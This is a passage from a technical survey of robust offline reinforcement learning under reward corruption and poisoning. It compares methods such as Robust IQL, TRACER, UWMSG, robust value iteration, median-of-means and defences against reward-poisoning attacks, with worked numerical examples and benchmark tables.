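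### When the false reward is the usual one

ADG fails in the previous section's room, where a fault raises every reward from about 1 to about 5, for much the same reason a reward model does: the detector learns that 5 is normal there. At ᾱ = 0.64, a logged 5 enters the network as 4, and the predicted noise is (4 − 0.8 × 5) / 0.6 = 0. If one record had kept its correct reward of 1, its predicted noise would be (0.8 − 4) / 0.6 = −5.3. ADG could flag the only accurate reward in the room and change it to about 5.

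*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes diffusion detectors as estimating the distance between an input and its denoised version. It derives a related score that ranks records in the same order as their distance from their nearest neighbours in the data. The shower's false readings are identical, so they are one another's nearest neighbours and their distance is close to zero.

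A false value that repeats can sometimes still be detected. Liu and colleagues also replaced a random 30 percent of actions with zeros. On the half-cheetah log, this reduced the score to 3.8, and repair raised it to 31.3, compared with 38.9 on clean data. The false value was the same every time, but most actions in similar situations were still correct, and the neighbouring steps were inconsistent with the zeros. In the shower example, the neighbouring readings are false too, and even the jump in reward as the robot enters looks normal if it happens on every visit.

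Training at higher noise levels does not solve the problem. Daras and colleagues note that their method works well for blur but less well for colour shifts and fog, which alter a whole image in the same direction and take more noise to hide. Rewards show a similar difference. At ᾱ = 0.5, the divergence is 0.012 for random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.125 for a constant shift of 0.5. Enough noise to hide the shift would also hide most other information in the record. And if every reward in a room is shifted, the network has no accurate rewards there from which to learn the right value.

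Wei and colleagues trained a diffusion model to control a robot that sorted red and blue blocks into two bins. They used 50 correct demonstrations and 200 with a consistent error, in which the colours went into the opposite bins. When the model learned from both sets at every noise level, only 26 percent of the blocks it placed went into the correct bin, even with the best weighting of the two sets that they found. When they used the reversed demonstrations only at low noise levels, where the model learns how to grasp a block but not where to take it, 98.2 percent went into the correct bin. This worked because they had told the program which 50 demonstrations were correct. Otherwise, the reversed sorting would have looked normal, since it outnumbered the correct sorting four to one.

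## Disagreement among an ensemble of value functions

Reward models and diffusion detectors compare a record with similar records. Another way to look for corruption is to train an ensemble of Q-functions on the same log and measure how much their estimates differ for each record. A wide spread means that the record's value is uncertain given the log, and corruption is one possible reason. Many offline algorithms already train more than one Q-function, so this check takes little extra computation.

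### Why the estimates spread

Each Q-function is a neural network with its own random starting weights. Training moves all of their estimates towards the same target for each record, r̂ + γ · V(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. If hundreds of similar records have similar targets, the networks end up with nearly the same estimate despite their different starting weights. Their estimates can differ more around a false reward of 30 when other rewards are about 1. One network may fit the false record closely, another may stay near the values of similar records, and a third may fall in between.

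This tendency is plausible but not guaranteed, because networks flexible enough to reproduce every target would all give the same wrong value. The networks also estimate total future reward, so an incorrectly logged next state can widen their disagreement even when the logged reward is correct.

Here are five estimates for each of two records:

| | Five estimates | Mean | Second-lowest | Penalty |
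|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Record B | 6, 9, 10, 12, 13 | 10 | 9 | 1.0 |

A learner that uses the mean estimate treats the two records alike, but one that uses the second-lowest estimate lowers A's value by 0.1 and B's by 1.0. This penalizes disagreement without requiring anyone to decide whether B is corrupt. If the estimates are normally distributed, the second-lowest of five is on average about half a standard deviation below the mean.

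### How Robust IQL works

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, built this penalty into Robust IQL, or RIQL. Their starting point was the standard algorithm IQL (implicit Q-learning), which repeats three updates:

1. Move Q(s, a) towards r̂ + γ · V(s′).
2. Move V(s) towards the Q-values of the logged actions. Errors count 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when it is below, so V leans towards the better actions.
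3. Train the policy to imitate each logged action with weight exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), where β is 3.

IQL never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the log. RIQL keeps this structure and makes three changes.

The first is to normalise the states. RIQL subtracts the mean μ from each number in a state and divides by the standard deviation σ, with both calculated over all states and next states in the log:

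s ← (s − μ) / σ

This keeps features with large values from dominating. Earlier researchers found little benefit from it on clean data, but Yang and colleagues found that it helped considerably on corrupted data.

Next, RIQL replaces the squared loss in the Q-function update with the Huber loss. For a residual x = r̂ + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a), this is

- x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ
- |x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a record affects the estimate. With the Huber loss, the slope grows until the residual x reaches |x| = δ and then stays at 1. If δ is 1, a residual of 30 has twice the effect of a residual of 0.5, compared with 60 times the effect under the squared loss.

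A smaller δ therefore starts limiting the influence of outliers at smaller errors. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite in an appendix, writing that a small δ makes the loss resemble the squared loss. Anyone reusing their settings would need to check which version the code follows.

The third change is to the ensemble. Standard IQL trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate. RIQL trains K of them, sorts their estimates and takes the one at position

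α · (K − 1) + 1

With K = 5 and α = 0.25, this is the second-lowest estimate. With α = 0.1, the position is 1.4, four tenths of the way from the lowest estimate to the second-lowest, and the penalties for A and B rise to 0.16 and 2.8. Setting α = 0.5 gives the middle estimate, and both penalties are zero.

Always taking the minimum of the ensemble's estimates can be too pessimistic. When the log contained false next states, the low estimates reduced V, which reduced the next round of targets, so the values kept falling. Using a quantile instead lets the user choose a milder penalty.

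The chosen estimate replaces Q in the second and third updates, so the penalty also affects which actions the policy copies. If A and B come from states with the same V, the difference of 0.9 between their penalties makes A's weight about 15 times B's, since exp(3 × 0.9) ≈ 15. RIQL keeps both records in the log and never labels B as corrupt.

### What the theory covers

Yang and colleagues prove that, with the Huber loss, the estimates approach the correct targets as the log grows, even if the errors are occasionally extreme. The proof requires the errors for each state and action to average zero. Sensor noise may meet this condition, but a shower that always gives a reward of 1 instead of 0 does not.

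They also bound the value that IQL loses through corruption. Apart from ordinary imitation error, the loss is at most

2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, M measures how poorly the log covers the relevant policies, ζ is the total corruption and N is the number of records. The bound shrinks to zero if total corruption grows more slowly than the log. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R_max, no policy is worth more than 100 · R_max, and the bound falls below that only if Mζ/N is less than 1 in 40,000. The proof also assumes that the learner has already found the correct value function. It therefore does little to explain the experiments, which corrupted 30 percent of the records.

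### Penalties on clean and attacked records

Yang and colleagues plotted the ensemble mean minus the α-quantile during training to check that corrupted records receive larger penalties. They found that corrupted records could receive a heavier penalty than clean ones, and that the penalty grew with more Q-functions (K) or a smaller α. They tested ensembles of two, three and five Q-functions, and α values of 0.25 and 0.40.

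The curves are shown without exact values, the name of the task, or the type of attack. They may come from a log with false states or next states, so they are weak evidence that false rewards cause disagreement. They also compare whole groups of records. Even if the average penalty is higher for attacked records, many clean records may have larger penalties than many attacked ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of RIQL separately. On two walking-robot tasks, IQL with a single Q-function did notably worse than standard IQL under every type of corruption except false next states, so taking the lower of two estimates seems to help. But replacing this minimum with the quantile was less useful for corrupted rewards than for corrupted states or actions. The Huber loss was more useful for rewards, and normalisation helped with every type of corruption. When they corrupted all four parts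 of the records at once, the Huber loss contributed most.

### Scores with corrupted rewards

The main experiments used logs from three simulated walking robots, recorded while an agent was still learning. Yang and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of the rewards with the same random values and sign flips that Xu and colleagues later used. The scores are averages over four random seeds, with 100 again roughly expert performance:

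| Method | HalfCheetah, random | Walker2d, random | Hopper, random | HalfCheetah, flipped | Walker2d, flipped | Hopper, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
| EDAC | 38.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 40.3 | 57.3 | 21.2 |
| MSG | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.9 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| CQL | 32.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | −1.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 |
| IQL | 42.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 42.6 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
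| RIQL | 43.6 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 44.1 | 85.0 | 65.8 |

RIQL had the highest score in every column except one. Its average lead over IQL was about 11 points with random rewards and 7 with flipped signs. With random errors in the next states, the lead was 39 points, so RIQL's overall average overstates its effectiveness against false rewards.

That overall average covers corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states. RIQL's score fell from its clean-log level by 17.0 percent under random corruption and 22.0 percent under adversarial corruption. IQL's fell by 31.2 and 46.0 percent. Behaviour cloning's fell by only 0.4 and 13.4 percent, but its score on clean logs was much lower.

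The Huber loss can help when the corruption is harsher. When Yang and colleagues multiplied 30 percent of the rewards by −2, IQL's score on Walker2d fell to 22.9, while RIQL still scored 81.1. If similar records all have a true reward of r, this corruption lowers their average observed reward to 0.7r − 0.6r = 0.1r, but their median is still r. An estimate fitted with a squared loss follows the average, while one fitted with a loss that limits the effect of outliers can stay closer to the median. On Hopper, however, RIQL's score also fell, to 35.5, against 24.7 for IQL.

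RIQL improved on IQL by less when the log contained better behaviour. On logs with random rewards in which half the data came from an expert, IQL averaged 94.2 and RIQL averaged 99.1. Most of the difference came from Hopper, where the results varied widely between seeds.

The advantage was larger in four maze tasks with sparse rewards. With 20 percent of the rewards randomised, IQL averaged 5.6 and RIQL 33.0. However, in two of the mazes, including the one where it scored highest (61.0), RIQL used three Q-functions with α = 0.5, which selects the middle estimate and so applies no systematic penalty for disagreement. The improvement there must have come mainly from something else, such as the Huber loss.

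Yang and colleagues chose K, α and δ from 24 combinations, separately for each task and type of attack. An analyst with a real log could not tune them this way. The size of the log may matter too. In Xu and colleagues' tests, which mostly used shortened logs, Robust IQL did worse with random rewards than behaviour cloning did.

### Why EDAC and MSG failed

EDAC and MSG also train ensembles, and they use more Q-functions than RIQL. But with random rewards, EDAC scored 4.3 on Walker2d and 2.6 on Hopper, both lower than behaviour cloning. In a separate test on Walker2d, corrupting 10 percent of the rewards made both EDAC and MSG perform much worse.

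EDAC and MSG use disagreement for ordinary pessimism, discouraging actions that are missing from the log. RIQL also penalises records that are in the log. An ensemble trained as if logged records were reliable can assign low values to unfamiliar actions and still learn from false rewards.

The way the policy learns probably matters more. Yang and colleagues tested a version of IQL that learned values in the usual way but trained the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value. With 10 percent of each part of the records corrupted, its score fell almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning. Such a policy can learn to choose actions whose values the Q-functions overestimate, whereas weighted imitation keeps it close to the actions in the records.

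Both methods did well in some tests. EDAC scored 100.8 on Hopper with randomly corrupted actions, the best result in that test, and MSG had the highest score on HalfCheetah with flipped rewards. When MSG gave less weight to records on which its Q-functions disagreed more, as Ye and colleagues had proposed, its average score with random rewards rose from 20.3 to 55.6. IQL, which uses just two Q-functions and weighted imitation, still did slightly better, with an average of 59.1.

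### TRACER's distribution of values

RIQL gives each record several single-number estimates of total future reward, while TRACER, the method in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, gives it a distribution of possible values. Each of TRACER's five value networks produces 32 sample values for a record.

TRACER treats the logged states, actions and rewards as evidence about this distribution. In Bayesian terms, it wants the posterior, which is the distribution of values given that evidence. Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical, so TRACER uses variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution as an approximation. This adds three steps to training:

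1. Three additional networks predict the action, the reward and the state. Each uses the value distribution and other parts of the record.
2. One part of the loss penalises differences between these predictions and the logged data.
3. Another part substitutes each prediction for the logged element and penalises any resulting change in the value distribution.

For rewards, the second step is like checking residuals with a reward model, except that the prediction also depends on the estimated value. TRACER uses the Huber loss here too, which limits the influence of any single extreme reward.

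It then measures uncertainty by the entropy H of the value distribution, which is higher when the values are more spread out. The record's weight in the additional loss is

1 / exp(H)

For a uniform distribution, exp(H) is the width. If the values for record A were spread evenly from 9.8 to 10.2, the width would be 0.4 and the weight 2.5. If the values for record B were spread evenly from 6 to 13, the width would be 7 and the weight 1/7, or about 0.14. TRACER also rescales the entropies within each batch, so its weights would differ from these. The policy learns by weighted imitation, as in RIQL.

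### How well entropy identifies corrupted records

The TRACER paper tested whether corrupted records had higher entropy. Every 50 training epochs, it drew 500 batches, each with 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, and counted how often the corrupted group had the higher average entropy. The count rose unevenly during training. Corrupted records also tended to have higher entropy when TRACER did not use entropy to weight the loss, so the weighting alone does not explain the difference.

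Comparing averages is much easier than classifying individual records. If the entropies are normally distributed and those of corrupted records are half a standard deviation higher on average, the corrupted group of 32 will have the higher average in about 98 percent of batches. But if an analyst picks one clean and one corrupted record at random, the corrupted one will have the higher entropy only 64 percent of the time. A poor detector can therefore get a high count in this test.

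The logs also had a mix of errors in states, actions, rewards and next states. Each had a 30 percent chance of corruption, so about 76 percent of records contained at least one error. The test does not measure how well entropy would identify a record in which only the reward was false.

TRACER scored higher than RIQL when all four parts of the data were corrupted. Over three walking-robot tasks with random and adversarial errors, TRACER averaged 24.5, RIQL 20.3, IQL 18.3 and behaviour cloning 16.0. These scores are all low, and TRACER's advantage shrank as corruption increased. On Hopper, TRACER scored 79.6 to RIQL's 43.9 when about 34 percent of records contained an error, but 19.7 to RIQL's 15.6 when about 94 percent did.

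When only rewards were corrupted, TRACER and RIQL were practically equal:

| Method | Average, random rewards | Average, flipped signs |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| RIQL | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| TRACER | 70.4 | 65.0 |

With corrupted rewards, TRACER did better than RIQL on Walker2d and worse on HalfCheetah, and the results on Hopper were mixed. The Bayesian method and the entropy weights therefore did not improve results overall, and training took about twice as long.

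The Huber threshold could matter more than the choice between the two methods. On Hopper with flipped rewards, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.01 raised TRACER's score from 51.3 to 82.2 in a test with two random seeds, though another table in the TRACER paper gives the tuned score as 71.7. The increase is consistent with the Huber formula, in which a lower threshold limits the influence of corrupted rewards at smaller errors.

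### Rare records and shared errors

A genuine reward can cause as much disagreement as a false one. For the robot that reached its goal three times in 1,000 records, the Q-functions might value one of the successes at 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The mean is 6 and the second-lowest estimate is 5, so the penalty is 1.0, the same as for record B. RIQL would then give less weight to some of the best actions in the log.

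Counting similar records can help separate the two cases. A wide spread is suspicious if the log holds hundreds of close matches, but normal if it holds only three. The count cannot show whether a rare record is genuine, and Zhang and colleagues' attacker would do the most damage by corrupting the rarest records.

TRACER can treat clean data as corrupted when rewards are random, even if data are plentiful. If an action leads to a reward of 0 half the time and 10 the other half, a correct value distribution is wide, so its entropy would be high even in a log with no errors.

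It is also a mistake to trust a record because the estimates agree. In the three-room house, all five Q-functions would learn the shower's false value of 10. They might give 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1, and the penalty would be zero. RIQL's Q-functions also share one estimate of V for the next state, so the shower's inflated value passes to the hallway records in all five, again without causing disagreement.

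Adding more networks does not solve this, because they all learn from the same sensor. An engineer could instead train each one on a different month of data. If the sensor failed in the last month, only the Q-function trained on that month would learn the false reward, and its estimate for the shower would differ from the others. If the sensor was faulty from the first day, all five would still agree on the wrong value.

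## Learning objectives that limit the effect of corrupted rewards

Robust objectives are designed to limit how much any small group of false rewards can change the learned policy, so the learner can tolerate false rewards without identifying them. Their guarantees hold only if an assumption about the corruption, usually a limit on its total amount, is correct.

### Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration

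Zhang and colleagues, who proved the lower bounds on unavoidable loss, also designed an algorithm that comes fairly close to them. Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration works backwards through an episode of H steps:

1. Randomly divide the log into H parts, one for each step.
2. Set the value after the last step to zero.
3. For step h, use robust regression to predict r̂ + V(s′) from the features of the state and action, where V(s′) is the value already calculated for the next step.
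4. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) from the prediction to get Q(s, a), and keep the result between zero and the largest reward still obtainable.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q, then move back one step.

Ordinary value iteration would use least squares in the third step, which lets one extreme reward pull the whole fit towards it. Zhang and colleagues replace least squares with any regression method that has a proven error bound when a fraction ε of its inputs is arbitrary. They split the log to simplify the proof and say that practical versions can skip the split.

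With full coverage, the penalty can be zero. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by a number ξ, which in a table of states and actions is the share of records that belong to the rarest pair. The true reward lost by the learned policy is then at most a constant times

sampling error + (σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The user does not need to know ε or ξ, provided that the regression method doesn't need them either. But ε must be smaller than ξ, because otherwise an attacker could rewrite every record of the rarest pair.

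For long episodes, the bound becomes uninformative well before that. Suppose 100 pairs appear equally often in the log, so ξ is 0.01, and episodes last 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 10. Even with no noise and a constant of 1, the bound falls below 10 only if ε is under 0.01 percent, or one record in 10,000.

The sampling error shrinks as the log grows, but the rest of the bound does not, because the number of records the attacker may change grows too. Robust regression can discount false rewards that are far out of range, but not zeros that the attacker has changed to ones, if the rarest pair normally produces both. Value iteration then passes the resulting error back to earlier steps. With the best possible coverage, the loss that remains however much data is collected is of order H³dε, while the lower bound is of order Hdε. It is not known whether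 a better algorithm could close this gap of a factor of H².

### A penalty that needs the contamination rate

Most logs do not cover every action, so the algorithm then needs its penalty. Leaving out constants and sampling error, the penalty for a pair that makes up a share p of the log is

H · √(ε/p)

An earlier penalty from online learning was H · ε/p. Here is what each does to the two-armed bandit described earlier, where an attacker may have changed 5 percent of the records:

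| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the log | 10% | 90% |
| Observed mean | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus √(ε/p) | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Mean minus ε/p | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The learner chooses arm 2 with either penalty. The older one is more accurate here, since 0.25 and 0.44 are the lowest true means the attack allows, but it grows much faster as p falls. In a simulation with a million records, Zhang and colleagues found that when coverage was poor, the older penalty rose far above the largest error an attacker could cause, while their own did not.

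The result depends on the ε the user supplies. If the user set it to 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the new penalty would leave arm 1 at 0.53 and arm 2 at 0.43, and the learner would choose arm 1. The bandit theorem implies that no setting is right for both a clean log and a poisoned one.

With a correct ε, the algorithm can compete with any policy that the log covers, even if the log does not cover the best policy. The ratio κ measures this coverage by comparing how often the policy visits a state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the log, taking the largest value over all pairs. If a good treatment plan uses some treatment in 20 percent of cases and the log contains it in 2 percent, κ is at least 10. The remaining loss is proportional to √(κε), so reducing ε to a quarter only halves the loss, whereas with full coverage it would fall to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues did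 not train an agent with the algorithm and left a version for neural networks to future work.

### Weighting records by how unusual they are

Ye and colleagues reduce the influence of records about which the rest of the log has little to say. They fit values by weighted least squares, dividing the squared error of record i by

σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

where α is a setting and uᵢ is the record's uncertainty:

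uᵢ = max |f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ)| / √(λ + Σⱼ (f(zⱼ) − f′(zⱼ))²/σⱼ²)

Here zᵢ is the record's state and action, λ is a positive constant, and the maximum is over all pairs of candidate value functions f and f′. The uncertainty is high if two candidates differ a lot at zᵢ but nearly agree on the rest of the log.

When values are a weighted sum of features φ, the uncertainty is at most

√(φ(zᵢ)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(zᵢ)), with Λ = Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)φ(zⱼ)ᵀ/σⱼ²

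The inverse square of this quantity is the effective number of records that bear on zᵢ. In the tabular case, if every record has full weight and λ is negligible, it equals the number of records of the state-action pair. A pair with 400 records has an uncertainty of 1/√400 = 0.05, and a pair with four records has an uncertainty of 0.5.

The formula is circular, because each weight depends on all the others. Ye and colleagues start with every σ² at 1, recalculate them all, and stop when none has more than doubled in a round. With α = 0.05, σ² for the common pair stays at 1. For the rare pair it rises from 1 to 10, then 32, and stops at 56. Each of the four rare records then counts about one fifty-sixth as much as a common one. The exact solution is 100, but Ye and colleagues prove that stopping early is accurate enough for their guarantee.

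This calculation uses states and actions but no rewards. Two records of the same state and action get the same weight even if one has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 30, so an analyst cannot use the weights to detect a false reward.

In a table, they do not even change the estimated reward. The four rare records have equal weights, so their weighted average is the same as their ordinary average. The protection comes from a pessimism penalty, which rises when records have low weights. If the total corruption is ζ and a rare pair has n records, the part of the penalty that covers corruption works out, leaving out constants, to

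αζ · σ/√n = ζ/n

because the exact weights give σ = 1/(α√n). This is the most that an attacker could shift the pair's mean by spending the whole budget on it. The weights matter more directly when different states share features. Giving an unusual record less weight then limits how far it can distort estimates for other states.

Under limited coverage, Zhang and colleagues' bound grows with the square root of the contamination rate. Ye and colleagues' bound is considerably better in theory because it grows in proportion to total corruption, ζ. It also matches the lower bound for linear problems if the log covers every direction of the feature space reasonably well. The theory sets α from a known ζ. If ζ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest making α proportional to 1/√n for n episodes, which preserves the clean-data rate as long as ζ is no more than about √n. For a million episodes, that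 allows a total corruption of about 1,000.

The rare records in a log are sometimes the accurate ones. In a log from the robot that settled in the shower, uncertainty weighting would give full weight to the false rewards and less to the accurate ones.

### The version for neural networks

The uncertainty formula is impractical for neural networks, so Ye and colleagues replace it with the spread of estimates from ten Q-functions. Their method, UWMSG, adds the resulting weights to MSG, the ensemble method that did poorly on corrupted rewards in Yang and colleagues' tests. UWMSG makes only one pass instead of repeating the calculation until the weights settle.

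Replacing the theoretical uncertainty with the ensemble's spread can change what the weights depend on. In a linear problem with normally distributed noise of fixed variance, the two are equal, and neither depends on the rewards. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Each of the ten networks learns from the observed rewards, so the practical weights may partly detect corruption, with the same weaknesses as any other ensemble.

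The paper also defines the weight in two ways. In the main text, σ² is the standard deviation of the ten estimates, with a minimum of 1. In the appendix, σ is the standard deviation multiplied by a tuned factor, then limited to between 1 and 10. If the standard deviation is 20 and the factor is 0.5, the record's weight is 1/20 under the main text's definition and 1/100 under the appendix's.

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on three simulated robots. One attack replaced 20 or 30 percent of the rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. The other multiplied 10 or 20 percent of the rewards by −3 or −5. The table gives average total reward over ten random seeds. SAC-N is an ensemble method that uses the lowest of its value estimates.

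| Task | Attack | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 7,300 | 4,340 | 7,128 | 7,358 |
| Walker2d | Random | 2,190 | 539 | −4 | −4 |
| Hopper | Random | 2,021 | 1,600 | 108 | 179 |
| HalfCheetah | Multiplied | 1,017 | 243 | −127 | −56 |
| Walker2d | Multiplied | 1,433 | 606 | 61 | 10 |
| Hopper | Multiplied | 751 | 651 | 29 | 112 |

UWMSG's reported average improvement over MSG is 104 percent, but that includes tests with false next states. On the six reward tests alone, the improvement is 84 percent. Nearly half of that comes from HalfCheetah with random rewards, where MSG's results varied greatly between seeds. EDAC and SAC-N, which use no weighting, did about as well as UWMSG on that test. The gains on Walker2d are more convincing because all three alternatives did badly there.

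Ye and colleagues tuned the weighting factor separately for each task and attack, and corruption was far above the level at which their theory guarantees clean-data performance. Their results are evidence that weighting helps in practice, but they do not test the guarantee or show whether the low weights fell on false rewards.

### Taking the median of several averages

Another approach replaces the average with a statistic that is hardly affected by a few extreme rewards. Median-of-means divides the rewards into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Suppose an action has 14 logged rewards of 1 and one corrupted reward of 100. The ordinary average is 7.6. With five blocks of three, four blocks average 1 and the other averages 34, so the median is 1.

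Three false rewards of 100 can corrupt the median of the five block averages. If they fall in different blocks, three of the averages are 34, and so is the median. This happens in 59 percent of random divisions of the 15 rewards. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an attacker who can place one bad value in each of half the blocks can move the median anywhere.

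Using more blocks protects the estimate against more false rewards. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) uses more than twice as many blocks as there are false values, which keeps the estimate within the range of the clean block averages. This requires blocks of fewer than 50 rewards if 1 percent of rewards are false, and fewer than five if 10 percent are. Averages of such small blocks are noisy, and the median of these averages can differ from the true mean when genuine rewards are skewed.

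*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from averages to Q-functions. The method divides the logged trajectories into K parts and trains a separate Q-function on each. In every state, the policy chooses the action with the highest median estimate across the K Q-functions. A more cautious version uses a lower quantile, as Robust IQL does. However, Robust IQL trains all its Q-functions on the same records, so they can all learn the same isolated error, whereas splitting the data means a false record affects only one of them.

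One method for heavy-tailed rewards, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, splits the data, trains a Q-function on each part and takes the median of their estimates. Such rewards can be genuine, as in stock trading. The experiments added random noise with an average of zero to every reward and used the standard algorithm SQL to train each Q-function. Splitting the data and taking the median raised scores by 30 percent on one HalfCheetah log and by 200 percent in the robot kitchen. Averaging the Q-functions instead did not help, because each had learned from less data and the average remained sensitive to extremes.

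These results do not apply directly to false rewards. Zhu and colleagues found that SAC-N, which resembles an extreme version of their cautious method, performed well under heavy-tailed noise. In Ye and colleagues' test, however, SAC-N failed completely on Walker2d when 30 percent of rewards were random. Noise that averages zero leaves the mean reward of each action unchanged, whereas replacing rewards changes it. The median also does not help against a constant sensor fault, because the fault affects every block.

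### Finding the best policy from inexact rewards

A learner can act well with inaccurate rewards as long as it ranks the best action above the others. *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL with Both Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Data Corruption* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that a learner can sometimes find an exactly optimal policy from a corrupted log, even though it can never determine the exact rewards.

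The algorithm uses a trimmed mean instead of median-of-means. For each state-action pair, it uses half the rewards to set a lower and an upper cut-off, at percentiles that depend on ε. It then moves any value in the other half that lies outside the cut-offs to the nearest one, and averages that half.

Suppose action A is truly worth 0.8 and action B 0.5, and genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each has 100 rewards to average, of which an attacker has changed three, to −1,000 for A and to 1,000 for B. If the cut-offs come out at 0 and 1 and the other 97 rewards keep their usual average, the results are:

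| | True value | Ordinary mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.8 | −29.2 | 0.776 |
| Action B | 0.5 | 30.5 | 0.515 |

Both trimmed means are slightly wrong, and more data would not correct them, but A's is still higher. If A's true value were 0.52, its trimmed mean would be 0.504 and the learner would choose B.

The deciding quantity is the action gap, the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one in any state that an optimal policy visits. For rewards with finite variance and enough data, Chen and colleagues prove that the learned policy is optimal if

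2H · (C · σ · √ε + εH) < action gap

where C is a constant. An obvious alternative would compare the loss of whole policies. But if a mistake costs 0.3 in a state that the agent reaches 1 percent of the time, the policies differ by only 0.003, so the corruption would have to be about 100 times less harmful to meet that condition.

The proven constants are too large for most practical use. C is at least 128, so in a one-step problem with σ = 0.1 and ε = 1 percent, the left side is at least 2.58, while the action gap cannot exceed 1. The result is more useful as evidence that exact recovery is possible than as a guide to how much corruption a particular log can withstand.

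The proof also assumes that the attacker changes at most a fraction ε of the records of each pair, with ε below 1/32. It therefore doesn't cover the attack used to prove the lower bounds or the faulty shower sensor.

### When features outnumber records

Penalties are harder to set when states have more features than the log has records. Tran and colleagues studied sparse problems, where only a few of the features matter, and found that Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration can become far too pessimistic.

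The learner does not know which features matter, so to make its penalty large enough for every state-action pair, it must assume the worst set of features for each pair separately. Suppose two of 100 on-off features matter, and each feature is on half the time. On average, one of the two is on. But almost every state has at least two of the 100 features on, so a penalty based on the worst two almost always counts two. Tran and colleagues show that with poor coverage this excess penalty can grow with the size of the log, which makes the guarantee useless.

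An actor-critic method avoids the need for pessimistic value estimates at every state and action. The actor proposes a policy, and the critic evaluates it with the value function that gives the policy the lowest value at the start of the episode, among all those consistent with a robust regression. Only this starting value needs to be pessimistic. Value iteration cannot limit pessimism in this way, because it chooses its policy after calculating the values and tends to pick actions whose values are too high.

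With the most accurate regression method, the loss from corruption grows with √ε, where ε is the contamination rate. With the faster method, it grows with the fourth root of ε, which at 1 percent contamination is 0.32 instead of 0.1, before other factors. Even with the faster method, nobody has an efficient way to solve the critic's search problem in general, because the search must also limit the number of features used.

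### Assuming that the attacker made the cheapest change

Assuming a limit on the amount of corruption doesn't help against an attacker who can alter every reward. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead assumes that the attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy. The attacker is assumed to make the smallest change to the rewards that lets this policy beat every alternative by a chosen margin, where the size of the change is the square root of the sum of squared changes.

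Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 0.9 for action A and 0.5 for action B, and an attacker wants B to appear better by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A's reward by 0.25 and raises B's by 0.25, giving observed rewards of 0.65 and 0.75. A learner that maximizes the observed rewards chooses B and earns a true reward of 0.5.

If the attack made the smallest change to the rewards that achieves a margin of 0.1, the defender can infer that the true rewards were 0.65 + t for A and 0.75 − t for B, for some t of zero or more. Choosing B is risky because t may be large, and choosing A earns only 0.65 if t is zero. Choosing each half the time earns 0.70 whatever t is, and no other policy has a higher guaranteed reward. The defender therefore earns 0.70 instead of 0.5, without recovering the true rewards.

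In longer tasks, Banihashem and colleagues compare the target with policies that differ from it in one action. If one of these policies scores below the target by exactly the margin, the attacker may have had to lower its score. Every possible set of true rewards equals the observed rewards plus adjustments that favour such policies. The defender uses linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to find the policy with the highest worst-case score. That policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its observed score.

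In a four-state example, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, compared with 0.03 for the defence policy and 0.34 for the best possible policy. (A figure caption assigns −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but that would contradict the paper's statement that the defence improved the score.) The defence also improved on the attacker's policy in two larger simulated tasks, as long as the defender did not underestimate the margin.

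A defender who knows only an upper limit on the margin does as well as one who knows it exactly, provided that an attack took place and the limit is high enough. This is because the defender can infer the margin from the smallest gap in the observed rewards. If the limit is too low, the defence does nothing. For example, a defender who considers margins only up to 0.05 would see the gap of 0.1 between A and B, conclude that nobody had changed the rewards, and choose B. An attacker who knows this can pick a larger margin, but must then change the rewards more.

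Setting the limit high lowers performance when the rewards are genuine. If A and B are truly worth 0.65 and 0.75, the defence still splits its choices evenly and gets an average reward of 0.70 instead of 0.75. The observed rewards are identical in the attacked and genuine cases, so the defender has to use other evidence to decide whether an attack is likely.

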